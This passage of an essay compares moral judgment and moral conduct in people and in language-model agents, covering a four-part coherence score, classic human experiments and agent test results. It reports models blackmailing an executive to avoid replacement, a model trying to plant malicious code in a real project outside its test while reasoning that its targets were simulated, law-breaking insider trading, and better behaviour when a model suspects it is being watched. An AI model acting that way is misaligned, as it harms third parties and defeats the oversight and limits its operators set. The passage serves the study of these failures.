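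Haas and colleagues add two complications. Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of which aren't moral, so a verdict may change for a legitimate reason. And people who use the same model around the world hold many different moral outlooks. According to Wasson and colleagues, the *Nature* paper argues that such a model should accommodate several sets of commitments at once. If so, giving different communities different verdicts wouldn't necessarily be a failure, but it would still be a failure if a change of punctuation altered the verdict for the same community.

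### Four properties of a coherent policy

Libert and colleagues turned these demands into a score and used it in tests of nine models acting as agents. An agent is a model that can take actions with software, such as sending a message or entering a code. They reason that a system's choices must have the same four properties for it to follow any moral standard reliably.

Suppose an agent monitors a chemical plant and finds a leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions say to wait for a manager's approval. Researchers test five versions of the leak, each worse than the last, and the agent intervenes in 10%, 30%, 20%, 80% and 90% of runs. The numbers are invented, and the formulas leave out the published corrections for chance.

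| Property | What it requires | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording the case doesn't change the choice | 1 − the spread between wordings, as a share of the largest possible spread (here 0.40) | 0.60 |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the choice doesn't swing back and forth | Net change ÷ total movement = 0.8 ÷ 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Decisiveness | The same case gets the same choice nearly every time | 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p) = 1 − 4 × 0.142 | 0.43 |
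| Pareto viability | If everyone involved prefers one option and the rules allow it, the agent takes it | 2 × success rate − 1 = 2 × 0.9 − 1 | 0.80 |

In the decisiveness formula, p is the rate of intervention at each step. The rate rises by 0.2, falls by 0.1, then rises by 0.6 and 0.1, so the total movement is 1.0. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four property scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Here it is 0.64.

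The models' actual averages across three scenarios ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and a high score in one scenario didn't predict a high score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the scenario in which a customer asks a financial company how it uses personal data. In that scenario, six of the nine models scored below 0.20 for decisiveness, so they often treated identical customers in opposite ways.

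The score doesn't depend on which option a model chooses. In the case of the financial company's customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the details and Kimi K2.6 usually withheld them, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. Claude lost points because it still insisted on giving the information after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

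Decisiveness is the most debatable of the four, because the scenarios deliberately have two defensible options and a thoughtful person might choose differently on different days. Libert and colleagues also warn that training models to raise their decisiveness score could make them rigid, since the easiest way to be stable is to follow a fixed rule with a few exceptions. Pareto viability is easier to defend because it covers only cases where nobody disagrees.

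A model's conduct can also depend on its sampling settings. In a separate scenario about illegal insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs when it always picked the most likely next token, and in 53.3% at a moderately random setting. Three other models refused at every setting. A finding that a model won't trade illegally might therefore not hold when another company runs the same model with different settings.

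### People who judge well and act badly

*Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* (Lind, 2021) quotes Kohlberg's 1964 definition of moral judgment competence, which includes acting in accordance with one's judgments. None of the tests above shows whether people do this, because someone can rate arguments fairly and still cheat on their taxes.

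In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies of moral reasoning and behaviour. Of these, 57 found a significant link between the two, though many links were modest. The evidence was strongest for differences between delinquents and other young people, and weaker for honesty and altruism. He found little evidence that people at the postconventional level were better at resisting social pressure when they had to act.

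Stated values may be a worse guide to conduct than reasoning is. Lind recounts that in 1912 the psychiatrist Levy-Suhl was surprised to find that juvenile delinquents held the same moral values as other young people. He could not have told the two groups apart by asking only whether stealing was wrong.

Conduct can be ambiguous too. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat and recorded who did. Lind points out that a child who didn't cheat may have had high standards or may have known the answers already. A child who did cheat may have been helping a friend.

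Experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues in the 1990s came closer to separating knowledge of what is fair from fair behavior. Students had to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to another participant. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The experimenters provided a coin and told the students that most people thought tossing it was the fairest way to decide. About half the students tossed it, and roughly nine in ten of those gave themselves the better task, though a fair coin would have given it to about half of them. In a later version, students who tossed the coin in front of a mirror behaved fairly.

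Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning a wish to appear moral, even to oneself, without making the sacrifice that being moral requires. He distinguished it from sincerely meaning to be fair and then finding the sacrifice too great. If an interviewer had asked these students about fairness, they would probably have given a good argument for tossing a coin, but the interviewer would have learned little about who would get the raffle tickets.

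People can also act badly because they're in a hurry. In a 1973 study, John Darley and Daniel Batson had theology students walk past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a short talk. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered help, against 10% of those who were running late. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, but they weren't significantly more likely to help than the others.

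### What models say and what they do

In research on language models, "action" often means an option the model picks in writing. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat and colleagues compared the stage of each model's argument with the choice it made in the same answer. The two were fairly closely related overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, particularly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave Stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was smallest in two large models trained to reason at length.

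This may be a real incoherence, but it is hard to tell because Kohlberg's theory does not assign stages to choices. An argument for stealing the drug followed by a recommendation not to steal it would be a clearer mismatch. The study also examined only what the models wrote, not how they act.

Tests of models as agents come closer to measuring conduct. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at a simulated company, where some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Libert and colleagues note that calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed the rate of blackmail more than removing the conflict between its goals and the company's did.

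The most detailed comparison so far came out of an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network, but it also tried to slip malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

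During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation without internet access to find out whether that belief explained its behaviour (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its work so far to include facts showing that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In each replay, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

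After about four added facts, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking, even with 16 added facts. Facts like these should alter a verdict, and they changed the model's stated judgment but not its conduct.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Part of the inconsistency may therefore come from how the question influences the model's answer, so an exact percentage for how often models say one thing and do another would mean little.

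Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems, which doesn't suggest that the models carefully weighed the harm and then dismissed it. When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often relied on bad arguments. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers have such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which was the convenient conclusion for a model trying to finish its task. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

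Good behaviour in the replays is ambiguous too, as it is when a child doesn't cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than earlier Claude models, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its conduct.

### Absent reasoning or weak control?

The theology students could explain the duty to help strangers, and most of those with time to spare acted on it. The duty had some influence on what they did, but being late easily overrode it, so it would be odd to conclude that they couldn't reason about helping strangers. The same might be true of a model that recognises harm when asked about it but ignores it halfway through a long task.

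For a moral justification to fit a model's conduct, the consideration it cites has to affect the model's behaviour at least some of the time. In one of Libert and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive service to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension. This suggests that moral features can influence what models do. But the 99-point swing from rewording came from the same model, so any influence they have is easily lost.

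In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 attacked in every run the researchers observed when it was given 16 facts about the maintainer. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. This suggests that a prohibition worked far better than information about who would get hurt. A model that held back only because of the prohibition would be obeying an order, which is useful in an agent but isn't much evidence of moral reasoning.

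Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they didn't test this. If they are right, the model has learned to judge such attacks correctly in conversation but has learned much less about applying that judgment while it works. People can have a gap like this too, but they remember what they did, so the theology student who walked past may feel ashamed that evening and stop next time. A model usually starts its next conversation with no record of what it did in the last one.

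Libert and colleagues say their data fit two explanations for the inconsistency they found. A model may have a stable moral policy that irrelevant wording and competing goals partly hide, or it may have no policy, only a tendency to produce whatever verdict suits the exact text. Averaging over many wordings won't show which explanation is right, since Wasson and colleagues showed that averages can produce a tidy ranking that a model never used. A fairer test would be to infer the supposed policy from one set of cases and use it to predict the model's choices in new ones, including choices it makes as an agent. If the predictions were no better than guesses based on the wording, there would be little reason to believe in a hidden policy.

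A further experiment could help distinguish a model that doesn't reason morally from one whose moral reasoning has little control over its actions. Researchers could have the model answer the question about harm during its task, just before it acts, instead of in a separate conversation. If the attacks stopped, the model would be able to act on its judgment but would often fail to bring it up. If it wrote that the attack would hurt a real person and then attacked anyway, that failure would no longer explain its behavior. The researchers would also need to test an equally long interruption about something irrelevant, because any pause might change what the model does next.
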